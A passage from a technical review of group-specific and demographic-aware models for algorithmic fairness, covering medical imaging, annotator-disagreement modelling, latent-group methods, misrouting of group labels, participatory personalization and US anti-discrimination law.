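Puyol-Antón and colleagues judge fairness by how similar the scores are across groups, so they rank separate models as the best of their remedies. But balanced batches gave higher scores than separate models for all five minority groups, including the two not shown, and that model can be used without knowing a patient's race. The balanced dataset gave the most even scores of all, but it made the outlines much worse for everyone. It had only 87 people per group, the size of the smallest one.

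Both of the better remedies also broke the no-harm condition, lowering the score for White people by about 2.5 points. The drop is surprising for separate models, because the White group's network had plenty of White people's scans and trained on nothing else in its second half. A difference in the training schedule may be responsible. The averages count each group equally, so they don't show that accuracy fell for most of the people scanned.

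With FairSDE's fallback rule, a designer could keep the ordinary pooled model for White patients and use the balanced-batch model for everyone else, which would preserve the gains without the loss. The smallest group had only about ten people in the test set, so the exact scores for minorities are uncertain.

*A systematic study of race and sex bias* (2022) argues that a model specific to a patient's group may be fairer than a single model for all patients, since doctors are likely to know the patient's self-identified race. But it also found that heart measurements for a group were not always most accurate when that group made up most of the training data.

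Later work on heart scans supports rebalancing the training data of a single model. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), training the network more often on Black people's scans left no significant difference in segmentation performance between Black and White subjects. Reweighing the examples made segmentation worse for both groups. Cropping the images also improved performance and reduced the bias.

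### Skin disease: selecting useful images from other groups

In *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging* (January 2026), Xu, Duan and colleagues aim, like Tan and colleagues, to improve performance for every group without sacrificing another. They first used the Fitzpatrick-17k skin images, labelled with six skin types from lightest to darkest, to test which images a group-specific model should learn from.

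For patients with light skin (types 1 to 3), training on types 1 to 4 worked best, 2.1% better than training on all types. Adding images of type 4 skin helped, but adding the darkest types hurt. For patients with dark skin, an expert trained only on dark skin was less accurate than one trained only on light skin, probably because there were many more light-skin images.

Their method, SPARE, trains a full network for each group but gives every image in the dataset its own weight,

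w = exp(−d), with d = αd_c + (1 − α)d_g.

Here d_c is the size of the smallest change to the image that would alter its predicted diagnosis. It is small for borderline cases, which are the most useful for improving the classifier. The distance d_g is the size of the smallest change that would make a group classifier assign the image to the target group, so it is zero if the classifier already does. An image with d = 0.1 has a weight of 0.90, and one with d = 1 has 0.37.

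This refines Dwork and colleagues' approach, which gives all outside examples the same weight θ. The next table compares SPARE with simpler designs on age groups from the ISIC 2019 skin images, using ResNet-18. The scores are F1, averaged over three runs.

| Group | Pooled network | Shared encoder, separate heads | Separate networks | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | 0.490 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.517 |
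| Light skin | 0.449 | 0.459 | 0.453 | 0.488 |
| Younger | 0.743 | 0.752 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Older | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.796 |

Networks trained only on their own group's images gained 0.002 to 0.006 over the pooled network, while SPARE gained 0.027 to 0.039. With a different network, VGG-11, fully separate training slightly lowered the scores for dark skin and older patients, but SPARE improved the scores for all four groups. The study doesn't report the spread between runs, so the small differences could be noise. SPARE's larger gains are more convincing because they recur across groups and networks.

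Weighting each image separately also worked better than giving a whole group one weight, which produced F1 scores of 0.495 for dark skin and 0.457 for light skin. SPARE with only the similarity distance, d_g, kept about 60% of the gain. Using similarity helped more than favoring borderline cases, but combining the two worked best.

The researchers also varied how much of the network the groups shared. Separating only the last layer gave 15% to 62% of the full gain, depending on the group, and separating about half of the layers gave 71% to 100%. As with FairMoE, most of the gain seems to come from changes inside the encoder, and extra parameters may account for some of it. FairMoE reached almost the same scores as SPARE on the Fitzpatrick images.

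*Fair Distillation* (2024) trains a "teacher" network for each group and then a single "student" network that learns from all the teachers. Only the student is needed after training, but one network again has to fit all the groups' rules.

### Pretrained networks that adapt to the patient

Separate models should help less if a stronger network already serves each group well. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups*, which tests ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a transformer, on three datasets. Separate models raised overall accuracy by 1.4, 2.2 and 2.6 points with ResNet-50, but the gains with the more accurate Swin-T were only 0.1, 1.0 and 0.0 points.

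The study also introduces HyperAdapt. Like LoRA, it makes low-rank corrections to a pretrained network, but a second network calculates them from each patient's attributes. FairLoRA learns separate values for each group, whereas HyperAdapt can interpolate, so patients aged 59 and 61 get similar corrections. It can also apply what it learns from common combinations of attributes to rare ones.

The table gives overall F1 scores. HEAL is a pooled model that combines patient attributes with image features, so it is the kind of baseline that Tan and colleagues' study lacks.

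| Dataset and network | Pooled, images only | Separate models | HEAL | HyperAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, ResNet-50 | 0.502 | 0.507 | 0.521 | 0.538 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, Swin-T | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.621 |
| Retinal photographs, ResNet-50 | 0.576 | 0.586 | 0.601 | 0.613 |
| Retinal photographs, Swin-T | 0.614 | 0.599 | 0.632 | 0.656 |
| PAD-UFES-20 skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 0.596 | 0.595 | 0.594 | 0.644 |
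| PAD-UFES-20 skin lesions, Swin-T | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.727 |

HEAL beat separate models in five of the six comparisons, and HyperAdapt beat them in all six. For these images, giving one model the patient's attributes worked better than dividing the training data. With Swin-T, separate models raised accuracy on the retinal photographs but lowered the F1 score.

HyperAdapt's results on PAD-UFES-20 are weaker evidence about demographic groups than its results on Fitzpatrick, because the patient attributes in PAD-UFES-20 include lesion diameter and symptoms such as pain and bleeding. In Fitzpatrick, skin type is the only attribute. HyperAdapt raised F1 on Fitzpatrick by 4.9% for dark skin and 3.5% for light skin compared with the pooled ResNet-50.

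Its success depended on keeping the correction small. Even with a pretrained network, too much freedom to adapt to each group can cancel the benefit. A version that generated full sets of weights needed 184 million extra parameters, and its accuracy on the Fitzpatrick images was 51.8%, slightly below the pooled model's 52.2%. The final version needed 2.5 million and reached 56.3%. Increasing the rank of its correction from 4 to 16 lowered accuracy to 52.0%.

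## Predicting how different groups judge the same text

When people rate how offensive a comment is, the right prediction for each person is the rating that person would give, whereas whether a patient has glaucoma does not depend on who reads the scan. If researchers assign comments to people at random, every group reads the same kind of text, so the groups differ only in their labelling functions. In theory, group-specific models should help most in this case.

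Developers usually train classifiers on the majority's label, which discards the minority's view. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) instead trained a network to predict each rater's answer from the text, an embedding of the rater (a learned list of numbers) and the rater's groups. A moderator then chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws juries of matching raters from the dataset, predicts their ratings and takes the median of the juries' average ratings.

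On toxic comments, jury learning's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, they gave non-White raters 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset, and these juries changed 14% of the classifications. Jury learning uses groups mainly to select people, and its predictions can differ between two members of the same group.

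### DEM-MoE

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes DEM-MoE, a mixture of experts that gives groups a larger role. Its input combines embeddings of the text, the rater and the rater's demographic attributes. A different team built FairMoE. The final version of the DEM-MoE paper appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

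The gate uses the whole input to pick two or three experts, and a linear layer turns their weighted output into a rating. No expert belongs to a group in advance. The training loss combines the squared prediction error with several other terms:

- **Balance.** If expert i receives cᵢ inputs and the average is c̄, the penalty is the standard deviation of min(cᵢ/c̄, 1). Everything above the average counts as 1, so experts can be unequally busy as long as none is neglected.
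- **Separation of experts.** One term discourages experts from producing similar outputs for the same input, and another rewards the gate for scoring experts differently on different inputs.
- **Separation of groups.** A further term measures how much expert use differs between subgroups, such as men and women. Xu and colleagues intend it to encourage specialisation, but the printed formula adds the difference to the loss, which would discourage it. The sign is probably a misprint.
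- **Shrinkage.** Two terms pull the rater and demographic embeddings towards a standard normal distribution, which limits overfitting to people with few ratings.

The table describes the five datasets. Agreement is Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A profile is a full combination of attributes, such as sex, race, age and education. The last column compares DEM-MoE's average error with that of the other models, including jury learning and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

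| What people rated | Texts | Raters | Raters per profile | Agreement | DEM-MoE's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 107,620 | 17,172 | 6.8 | 0.27 | Best for every attribute |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 1.5 | 0.29 | Best except for race |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 2,230 | 589 | 1.2 | 0.29 | Best, but tied for gender |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 1.7 | 0.44 | Tied for best on gender and education |
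| Safety of chatbot replies | 350 | 123 | 2.6 | 0.24 | Worse than fine-tuned Llama |

DEM-MoE had its clearest win on toxicity, where it was best in every demographic comparison. Xu and colleagues attribute its success to frequent disagreement, ratings that demographics help to predict, and plenty of ratings per profile. Frequent disagreement can't be sufficient, because people disagreed most about safety, where DEM-MoE lost. The predictive value of demographics fits the results better. In a regression of ratings on demographics, the largest coefficient was 0.56 for safety and between 1.35 and 2.53 for the other datasets. Safety ratings use a three-point scale rather than a five-point one, but the safety coefficient is still the smallest when doubled to allow for this.

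The third condition does not fit the comparison between datasets. The safety data have about 900 ratings per profile and the doctor data only 16, yet DEM-MoE did well on the doctor data.

Xu and colleagues argue that DEM-MoE's advantage comes from its design rather than its parameter count, since the fine-tuned Llama had more trainable parameters (3.4 million against 2.5 million). But jury learning, which receives the same three kinds of information, had only 0.5 million. It also performed unusually badly on toxicity, even after extra tuning, so part of DEM-MoE's advantage there may come from a weak baseline. When the researchers averaged the predictions for each comment over its raters, DEM-MoE was only about as good as other leading models on toxicity.

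### How closely the experts follow groups

The gate learned to treat some groups differently. On politeness, expert use differed most between racial groups, and race was also the strongest demographic predictor of the ratings. On toxicity, two experts handled most people's ratings, while a third specialised in African Americans, people with master's degrees and conservatives. On safety, two experts dominated for everyone.

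The experts therefore do not each specialise in one group. Some of the alignment may also come from the loss term that compares groups, if training used it as intended, rather than from real differences in judgement. Shuffling the demographics among raters and retraining the model would test whether the demographics matter, but the researchers report no such test.

### Synthetic ratings for sparse groups

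Many profiles have too few raters to train on. Xu and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by asking language models to rate texts as a person with a given profile would. The table shows how far the ratings from the best model, Llama-3.3-70B, were from the human ratings, and how well the two correlated.

| Dataset | Average error if always predicting the mean | Llama's average error | Llama's correlation |
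|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Offensiveness | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Doctors' communication | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Politeness | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Safety | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Predicting the same mean rating for everyone would have been more accurate on politeness and doctors' communication. Llama still ranked the emails moderately well on politeness, so its main problem there was probably how it used the rating scale.

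The researchers then added synthetic ratings to DEM-MoE's training data. They tried training on synthetic ratings first and real ones afterwards, mixing the two equally, and giving more weight to synthetic ratings that seemed reliable or came from rare profiles. Mixing helped with offensiveness and safety. It helped little or not at all with politeness, and not at all with doctors' communication, where ratings depend heavily on personal experience.

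Randomly chosen profiles also helped more than profiles selected to represent different clusters of raters, so the gains may have come from having more ratings of each text rather than from better coverage of groups with little data. If a language model has learned only a stereotype of a rare group, it will repeat that stereotype in every synthetic rating, and adding more of these ratings won't correct the error.

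### The ecological fallacy

Suppose women give a comment an average offensiveness rating of 3.3 and men give it 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In a survey of 500 women and 500 men, this difference would be nearly five standard errors from zero. But if the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen woman would rate the comment higher than a randomly chosen man only 58% of the time. Sex would explain about 2% of the variance, and knowing it would reduce the typical prediction error by about 1%.

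The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which White raters were more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic. This doesn't mean that any particular White rater will do so.

Group averages become even less useful once a model has seen some of a person's own ratings, because those already reflect whatever the group contributes. For example, if people's average severity varies within a group with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each person's ratings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 1, the shrinkage formula for small groups gives equal weight to the group's average and the average of the person's own ratings after 4 ratings. After 22 ratings, the group's average has a weight of only 15%.

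### Group layers and random groups

Orlikowski and colleagues tested this on 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people, about 22 each, from the same source as DEM-MoE's toxicity data. The baseline was a shared text encoder with a separate head for every person. A second model added a layer for each demographic group between the encoder and the heads. A third had the same extra layers, but the researchers shuffled people among the groups, so any benefit from its layers could not come from demographics.

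The table gives F1 scores on comments that the raters had not seen in training. The models used age layers for the age rows and gender layers for the gender rows.

| Raters | Individual heads only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
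| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.2 |

None of the differences between models were statistically significant, including those for education and sexual orientation. For most groups, the shuffled version had the highest average score. The score for non-binary people is very uncertain because the sample included only 23.

This result concerns people whose ratings the model was trained on. It doesn't show whether demographics help predict a new person's ratings, or whether combining attributes would work better than using one at a time. The comments covered many subjects, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect group layers to help more when the text is about the raters' own groups.

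### Can a language model learn group patterns?

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) later addressed new raters and combinations of attributes. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The five tasks were intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. The model received either the text alone or the text with the rater's demographic attributes (age, gender, race and education), the rater's ID number, or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times.

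When the test set contained new texts but raters seen in training, demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. The rater's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID barely improved them further. When the raters were new, demographics gave a negligible gain over the text alone.

The model's gains for familiar raters did not carry over to new people, which suggests that it had not learned how age or race affects ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gains came mainly from raters with a unique combination of attributes, with no consistent gain for those with common combinations. The model seems to have used unique profiles to identify individual raters. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree, her profile identifies her as surely as an ID number.

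This matters for DEM-MoE because three of its datasets have fewer than two raters per profile, and 87% to 92% of their test raters also appeared in training. Success on those datasets is therefore weak evidence of group patterns. The toxicity data are better evidence because they have almost seven raters per profile, and only 40% of the test raters also appeared in training. DEM-MoE gives every rater absent from training the same default embedding, so it can distinguish these raters only by their demographics.

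Other studies also support modelling individuals, with exceptions. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used embeddings for raters and for the labels they usually gave, but no demographics. On a dataset of emotions in text, rater embeddings raised accuracy from about 63% to between 66% and 70%, depending on the network. However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which adding demographics improved predictions, but adding rater IDs made them worse than using the text alone. Whether modelling individuals helps therefore depends on the data and on how the model represents each person.

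### Grouping people by their values

People can also be grouped by their values instead of their demographics. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model used this "value profile" to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers tested this method on people outside the training data, but it still needed some of those people's ratings to write their profiles.

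They measured the usable information in a description of a person as

information = (test loss from the text alone) − (test loss from the text and the description).

On the four datasets with more than 30,000 ratings, value profiles kept over 70% of the information in the ratings the model used to write them. Demographics generally added a small and statistically insignificant amount. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys, where political affiliation predicted many answers and demographics beat value profiles.

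Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into clusters, with one shared value profile per cluster. On the safety data, two clusters kept 60% of the usable information and predicted ratings better than grouping people by country. The clusters differed mainly in their overall sensitivity to toxic language and were spread almost evenly across demographic groups. This may explain why DEM-MoE did poorly on safety, since the pattern in people's disagreements was not demographic. On OpinionQA, the clusters largely matched the divide between liberals and conservatives, even though the model that wrote the profiles had no demographic data.

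A designer with a few ratings from each person could therefore assign an expert to each cluster of similar raters, then check whether the clusters match any demographic group. For a new person with no ratings, the designer may have only demographics, and Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that demographics will rarely help much.

### Predicting a group's range of opinions

The ecological fallacy is less of a problem when the aim is to predict how opinions are distributed across a population. Developers may want such predictions so that a language model can reflect a country's range of views instead of giving a single typical answer. But a model still has to represent disagreement within each group.

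*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts different groups' judgments by prompting existing language models, without training separate experts. For each survey question, a model selects relevant attributes and builds groups from public population statistics. It then writes several perspectives for each group, predicts a distribution of answers from each perspective, and averages these distributions within and across groups.

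The researchers compared the predictions with real survey answers for 28,763 pairs of countries and questions. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Across four language models and two sets of questions, their method's distance was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, which uses a fine-tuned model for each of several broad communities. But a method that trained on real survey answers did better with one of the four models, where its distance was 0.217 and theirs was 0.292.

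A single "typical" member is a poor substitute for a group, even when the goal is only to predict the group's answers. In a test with one model, cutting the number of perspectives per group from several to one raised the distance from 0.211 to 0.314 for whole countries and from 0.267 to 0.381 for the demographic groups within them.

Giving every group equal weight also worked slightly better than weighting groups by population. Population weights would give the right answer if the group predictions and population shares were accurate. Wu and colleagues found larger errors in groups with more weight, so equal weighting probably helped by limiting the influence of bad predictions. Their population shares were also approximate, because they assumed attributes such as age and religion are independent.

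*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested OpinionGPT, which is closer to demographic experts because it has a separate low-rank adapter for each group. Each adapter was trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions. The paper compared ten of these adapters with their base model, Phi-3, prompted to answer as a member of each group. Each version answered each of 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times.

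For eight of the ten groups, the adapters matched the group's answers to single questions better than prompting did. Prompting often produced a single stereotyped answer, while the adapters often produced more disagreement than the real groups showed.

Williams and colleagues then compared the correlations between survey questions in the real and simulated groups. In the real survey, groups that value one thing more also tend to value certain others more or less. The researchers scored how similar the two patterns of correlations were, with 1 being a perfect match. Two random halves of the real survey scored 0.999, while the adapters scored 0.09 and prompting scored 0.16. When the researchers combined questions into 12 topics, the adapters scored −0.02 and prompting scored 0.24.

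Each correlation rests on only ten group averages, and neither method came close to the real pattern. Williams and colleagues suggest that separately trained adapters can diverge, whereas prompted answers all come from one shared model. But the adapters also learned from Reddit posts that the prompted model did not receive, so the posts could explain the difference instead of the separate training.

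## When group membership is unknown, wrong or may not be used

A demographic expert needs each new person's group attribute to select the classifier. That attribute may be missing or wrong, the person may withhold it, or the law may forbid its use.

If the group attribute is missing, a designer can average the experts' predictions, weighting each by the probability that the person belongs to its group. This average is the best possible group-blind prediction, by Jones and Glocker's formula, if the experts and the probabilities are accurate. Methods that learn groups from the data cannot do better from the input alone, but they can still beat a simple pooled model that falls short of this limit.

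### Learning the groups and the classifiers together

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, do without group labels entirely. Their method, DAFH, trains a small network to divide people into K parts by their ordinary features, and a logistic regression for each part. It applies Ustun and colleagues' two conditions, no harm and no envy, to the learned parts. The objective to maximise is the average over the parts of

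[R_k(h₀) − R_k(h_k)] + (1/K) Σ_j [R_k(h_j) − R_k(h_k)],

where R_k(h) is the error rate of classifier h in part k, and h₀ is the pooled classifier. The first bracket is the part's gain over the pooled model, and the sum is its gain over the other parts' classifiers.

The sizes of the parts change during training, which makes this objective unstable, so Cai and colleagues divide by the total number of people instead. The pooled model's errors then become a constant and drop out. With two parts, each person contributes

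(loss under the other classifier) − 3 × (loss under the assigned classifier).

Training therefore assigns people to the classifier that suits them and improves that classifier for them. But it also rewards errors that the other classifier makes on them, which reduces envy without improving anyone's prediction. The last steps replace yes-or-no assignments and errors with smooth approximations, add a penalty to keep most people from being placed in one part, and adjust everything by gradient ascent.

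The table shows accuracy with two parts, averaged over five random splits of the data. The middle column shows the accuracy of separate logistic regressions for two groups defined by the attribute in brackets.

| Dataset | Pooled model | Split by attribute | DAFH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult incomes (race) | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Rearrest for a violent crime (race) | 81.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| German credit (sex) | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
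| Bank marketing (age) | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

Splitting by the recorded attribute did worse than pooling on all four datasets, with the largest gap on the German data, which cover only 1,000 people. DAFH did best on all four. But its dividing network has a hidden layer of 100 units, while the pooled model is a plain logistic regression. There was no pooled network of similar size as a baseline, so it is unclear whether DAFH did better because it found groups or because it is more flexible.

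Cai and colleagues also report the share of people for whom the assigned classifier does at least as well as both the pooled classifier and the other part's classifier. On a fifth dataset, about rearrest for any crime, this share was 87.1%, although accuracy was only 65.7%. The share includes everyone the assigned classifier gets right, so the other 21.4% were counted because every classifier was wrong about them. Identical classifiers would score 100% on this measure.

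The learned parts matched demographic groups only loosely. On the rearrest data, non-White men under 45 were more common in one part and non-White women aged 25 to 45 in the other. Cai and colleagues imitated this by assigning those two groups to separate parts and everyone else at random. This split was 62.5% accurate, compared with 62.0% for a split by race and 64.7% for DAFH. Demographics therefore accounted for about a fifth of DAFH's advantage over the split by race, and that 0.5-point difference is well within the variation between runs.

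DAFH is therefore a poor substitute for a no-harm check on demographic groups. Cai and colleagues found no violations on the three datasets where they counted them, but they counted only harm to DAFH's own two parts. A part can do better overall while the older women in it do worse. The counts also come from the settings with the best test accuracy, which favours every method in the comparison. In theory, DAFH can match a split by a hidden attribute if the features reveal that attribute, but in that case a flexible group-blind model does not need separate classifiers.

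### Recorded attributes but unknown groups

Sometimes a designer has people's attributes but doesn't know which combinations matter. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called ROME.

1. Start with a rough assignment of people to G groups.
2. Fit a linear regression for each group, weighting people by their probability of belonging to it.
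3. Raise a person's probability for a group if its regression predicts their outcome well and their attributes are typical of it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.
5. Combine the regressions, using weights chosen to perform well under the worst plausible mix of groups.

The weights in step 5 are the same for everyone, so the method produces one linear model, not a set of experts. It assumes that each group follows a linear rule with the same amount of noise, and that attributes predict membership through a logistic model. In simulations that met these assumptions, with four groups and 8,000 people, it cut the worst group's mean squared error by 11% compared with a pooled regression. On real data, it sometimes found nearly identical groups or failed to converge.

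The second version is a mixture of experts. The gate sees attributes such as race, sex and age, while the experts see only the other features. Training minimises

(1 − α) × (average loss) + α × (loss of the worst learned group),

with α = 0.05. The group losses are a rough guide to who is badly served, because ROME multiplies each person's squared error by their weight in the group but divides by the number of people. If everyone has the same error, a group whose members have weights of 0.2 appears to have a lower loss than one whose members have weights of 0.9.

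The next table gives mean squared errors for the worst-served demographic group, averaged over ten runs. In the version of ROME shown, the gate receives all the features as input. The crime data describe communities, not individuals.

| Outcome | Network without attributes | Network with attributes | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school grades | 0.8300 | 0.8184 | 0.8127 |
| Violent crime rates | 0.0326 | 0.0285 | 0.0271 |
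| Incomes | 0.0053 | 0.0046 | 0.0049 |

Li and colleagues mainly compare ROME with models that do not receive the attributes as inputs, and ROME clearly beats those models. Compared with an ordinary network that does receive the attributes, ROME's error was 1% lower for grades, 5% lower for crime and 7% higher for incomes, so much of its advantage comes from having the attributes at prediction time. Li and colleagues use demographic groups only to audit the results and don't assume that the learned groups correspond to them.

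The ROME paper presents its method as an option where rules restrict the use of sensitive attributes in group-specific models. But two people who differ only in race can get different predictions, because the gate can weight the experts differently for them. A law against treating people differently by race would probably apply whether race affects the gate or an expert.

### Sending people to the wrong expert

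If a share q of a group goes to another group's expert, and these people are otherwise typical, the group's error rate is

(1 − q) × R(own expert) + q × R(other expert).

The group does better than under the pooled model only if q is below

[R(pooled) − R(own expert)] / [R(other expert) − R(own expert)].

Suppose a minority makes up 500 of 10,000 people and 5% of each group have the wrong label.

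| Group | Own expert | Pooled model | Other expert | Break-even share | With 5% misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 15% | 18% | 30% | 20% | 15.75% |
| Majority | 10% | 10.2% | 16% | 3.3% | 10.3% |

The minority still gains a lot, but the majority is now slightly worse off than under the pooled model. A majority gains little from its own expert, so a few wrong labels are enough to cancel the benefit. The 25 minority members sent to the wrong expert fare worst, with an error rate of 30% instead of 18%.

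Wrong labels can also lead to the wrong choice between an expert and the pooled model. Of the 950 people labelled as minority, 475 really belong to the majority. Across all 950, the minority's expert has an error rate of 15.5% and the pooled model 14.1%, so a rule like FairSDE's would reject that expert but still accept the majority's. The true minority would then have an error rate of 18.6%, because 95% of its members would get the pooled model and 5% the majority's expert. This is higher than before, although the rule is designed to harm nobody.

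A correct label can still be too broad. An expert for "non-White" patients is a pooled model for everyone in that category. If accuracy rises by 3.5 points for 80% of them and falls by 4 points for the other 20%, it rises by 2 points for the category as a whole, and the expert passes the no-harm check.

A separate "mixed" category for people who belong to two racial groups is usually small and varied. A designer can instead average the predictions of the two groups' experts, so that risks of 20% and 40% become 30%, but this assumes that the right answer lies halfway between them. The designer should test that assumption on people who report both groups before relying on it.

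### Letting people decline

*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) introduces "participatory systems", which let people choose at prediction time whether to report their group. Anyone who declines must get predictions at least as good as a group-blind model's, and reporting an attribute must improve a group's expected accuracy. The system shows people the estimated gain before they decide.

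Joren and colleagues use a variant of the earlier invented example, in which adding sex and age harmed one of four groups, to show why this can help. In the variant, the model that uses sex and age is wrong about all 24 older women and right about everyone else, while the group-blind model is right about the older women. If the older women decline to report and everyone else reports, nobody gets a wrong prediction.

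In the simplest system, people report either all of their attributes or none. A "flat" system lets them report any subset, and a "sequential" one asks for attributes one at a time, showing the gain at each step. The designer trains several models, including some for particular groups, and assigns the best one to each set of answers. A one-sided test then removes any request for data that does not produce a reliable gain. This approach requires evidence for using a group-specific model, whereas Ustun and colleagues require evidence against using it.

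The table gives error rates for logistic regressions on held-out patients, assuming people report their group attributes whenever it helps them. The last column is the share of the group attributes that the sequential system requested.

| Dataset | Patients | Everyone reports | All-or-nothing choice | Sequential system | Data requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | 29.1% | 28.9% | 24.3% | 58% |
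| Cardiac, eICU | 1,341 | 21.4% | 21.6% | 10.2% | 83% |
| Cardiac, MIMIC | 5,289 | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.7% | 92% |
| Colon cancer | 29,211 | 37.0% | 37.0% | 36.1% | 75% |
| Lung cancer | 120,641 | 19.6% | 19.5% | 18.9% | 58% |
| Intensive care | 7,797 | 20.4% | 20.4% | 11.1% | 75% |

The right to decline barely changed overall accuracy. Most of the improvement came from using several models, so these results are better evidence for group-specific classifiers than for consent. The sequential system also left one group in the MIMIC data worse off, with an error rate 1.6 points higher than under the group-blind model. The estimates for single groups are noisy. The eICU test set has only about 34 patients per group, and a predicted gain based on so few people may mislead a patient who sees it.

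Guessing a group for people who decline to report one is riskier than giving them the group-blind model. Joren and colleagues calculated that, for models with an input for each combination of attributes, a wrong group could raise the worst-affected group's error rate by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points across the six datasets. When they guessed patients' groups from similar patients in the intensive-care data, the overall error rate was 29.4%, 7.7 points above the group-blind model's. On the sleep apnea data, though, the guesses slightly improved accuracy.

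A clinic that lets people decline to report their group will also collect less data on those who do decline. Joren and colleagues warn against retraining a model on these records, because the people who report may differ from those who don't. They have not yet tested whether patients understand the displayed gains well enough to make good choices.

### US employment and credit law

US discrimination law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which includes basing a decision on a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which arises when a neutral rule has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. Demographic experts for race or sex are designed to treat people differently based on that characteristic.

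Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Section 703(l), added in 1991, specifically bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on any of these grounds. A hiring model with separate experts for men and women would be very hard to defend under these provisions, even if it were more accurate for both.

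The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers the same five characteristics, along with marital status, age and income from public assistance. A statistically sound scoring system may still use age if it does not count against elderly applicants.

In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed disparate-impact liability from the rules under this act, on the grounds that the act does not authorise it. The change follows a 2025 executive order that set a policy of eliminating such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That policy extends to employment, but an executive order cannot repeal Title VII, under which the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims since 1971.

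The new rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which had allowed lenders to reserve credit for people who shared a characteristic such as race. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critique from the consumer-law centre NCLC, argues that the change practically ends them at for-profit lenders. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading.

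Lenders therefore still may not use group-specific scoring, and the regulation gives them less reason to check whether a group-blind score works badly for some groups.

### Using the group only in training

Many fairness methods try to satisfy both legal theories by using the group attribute to train a model but hiding it at prediction time. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that this can be worse than using the attribute openly.

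Suppose an employer wants a certain share of men and a certain share of women to pass. The most accurate method is to rank men and women separately by their probability of being qualified and take the highest from each list, which amounts to setting a separate threshold for each sex. A model that isn't given each person's sex has to reach the same shares using features correlated with it. As a result, it passes some people while rejecting more qualified people of the same sex.

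Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with simulated hiring data in which only work experience matters, but women have less experience and longer hair. A method that used sex only in training nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired some less experienced men because theirs was long.

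They then used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme and added artificial discrimination by changing the labels of 25% of the admitted women to rejections. The other features identified gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). The method turned 43 acceptances into rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose features resembled men's. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% when accuracy fell by less than one further point.

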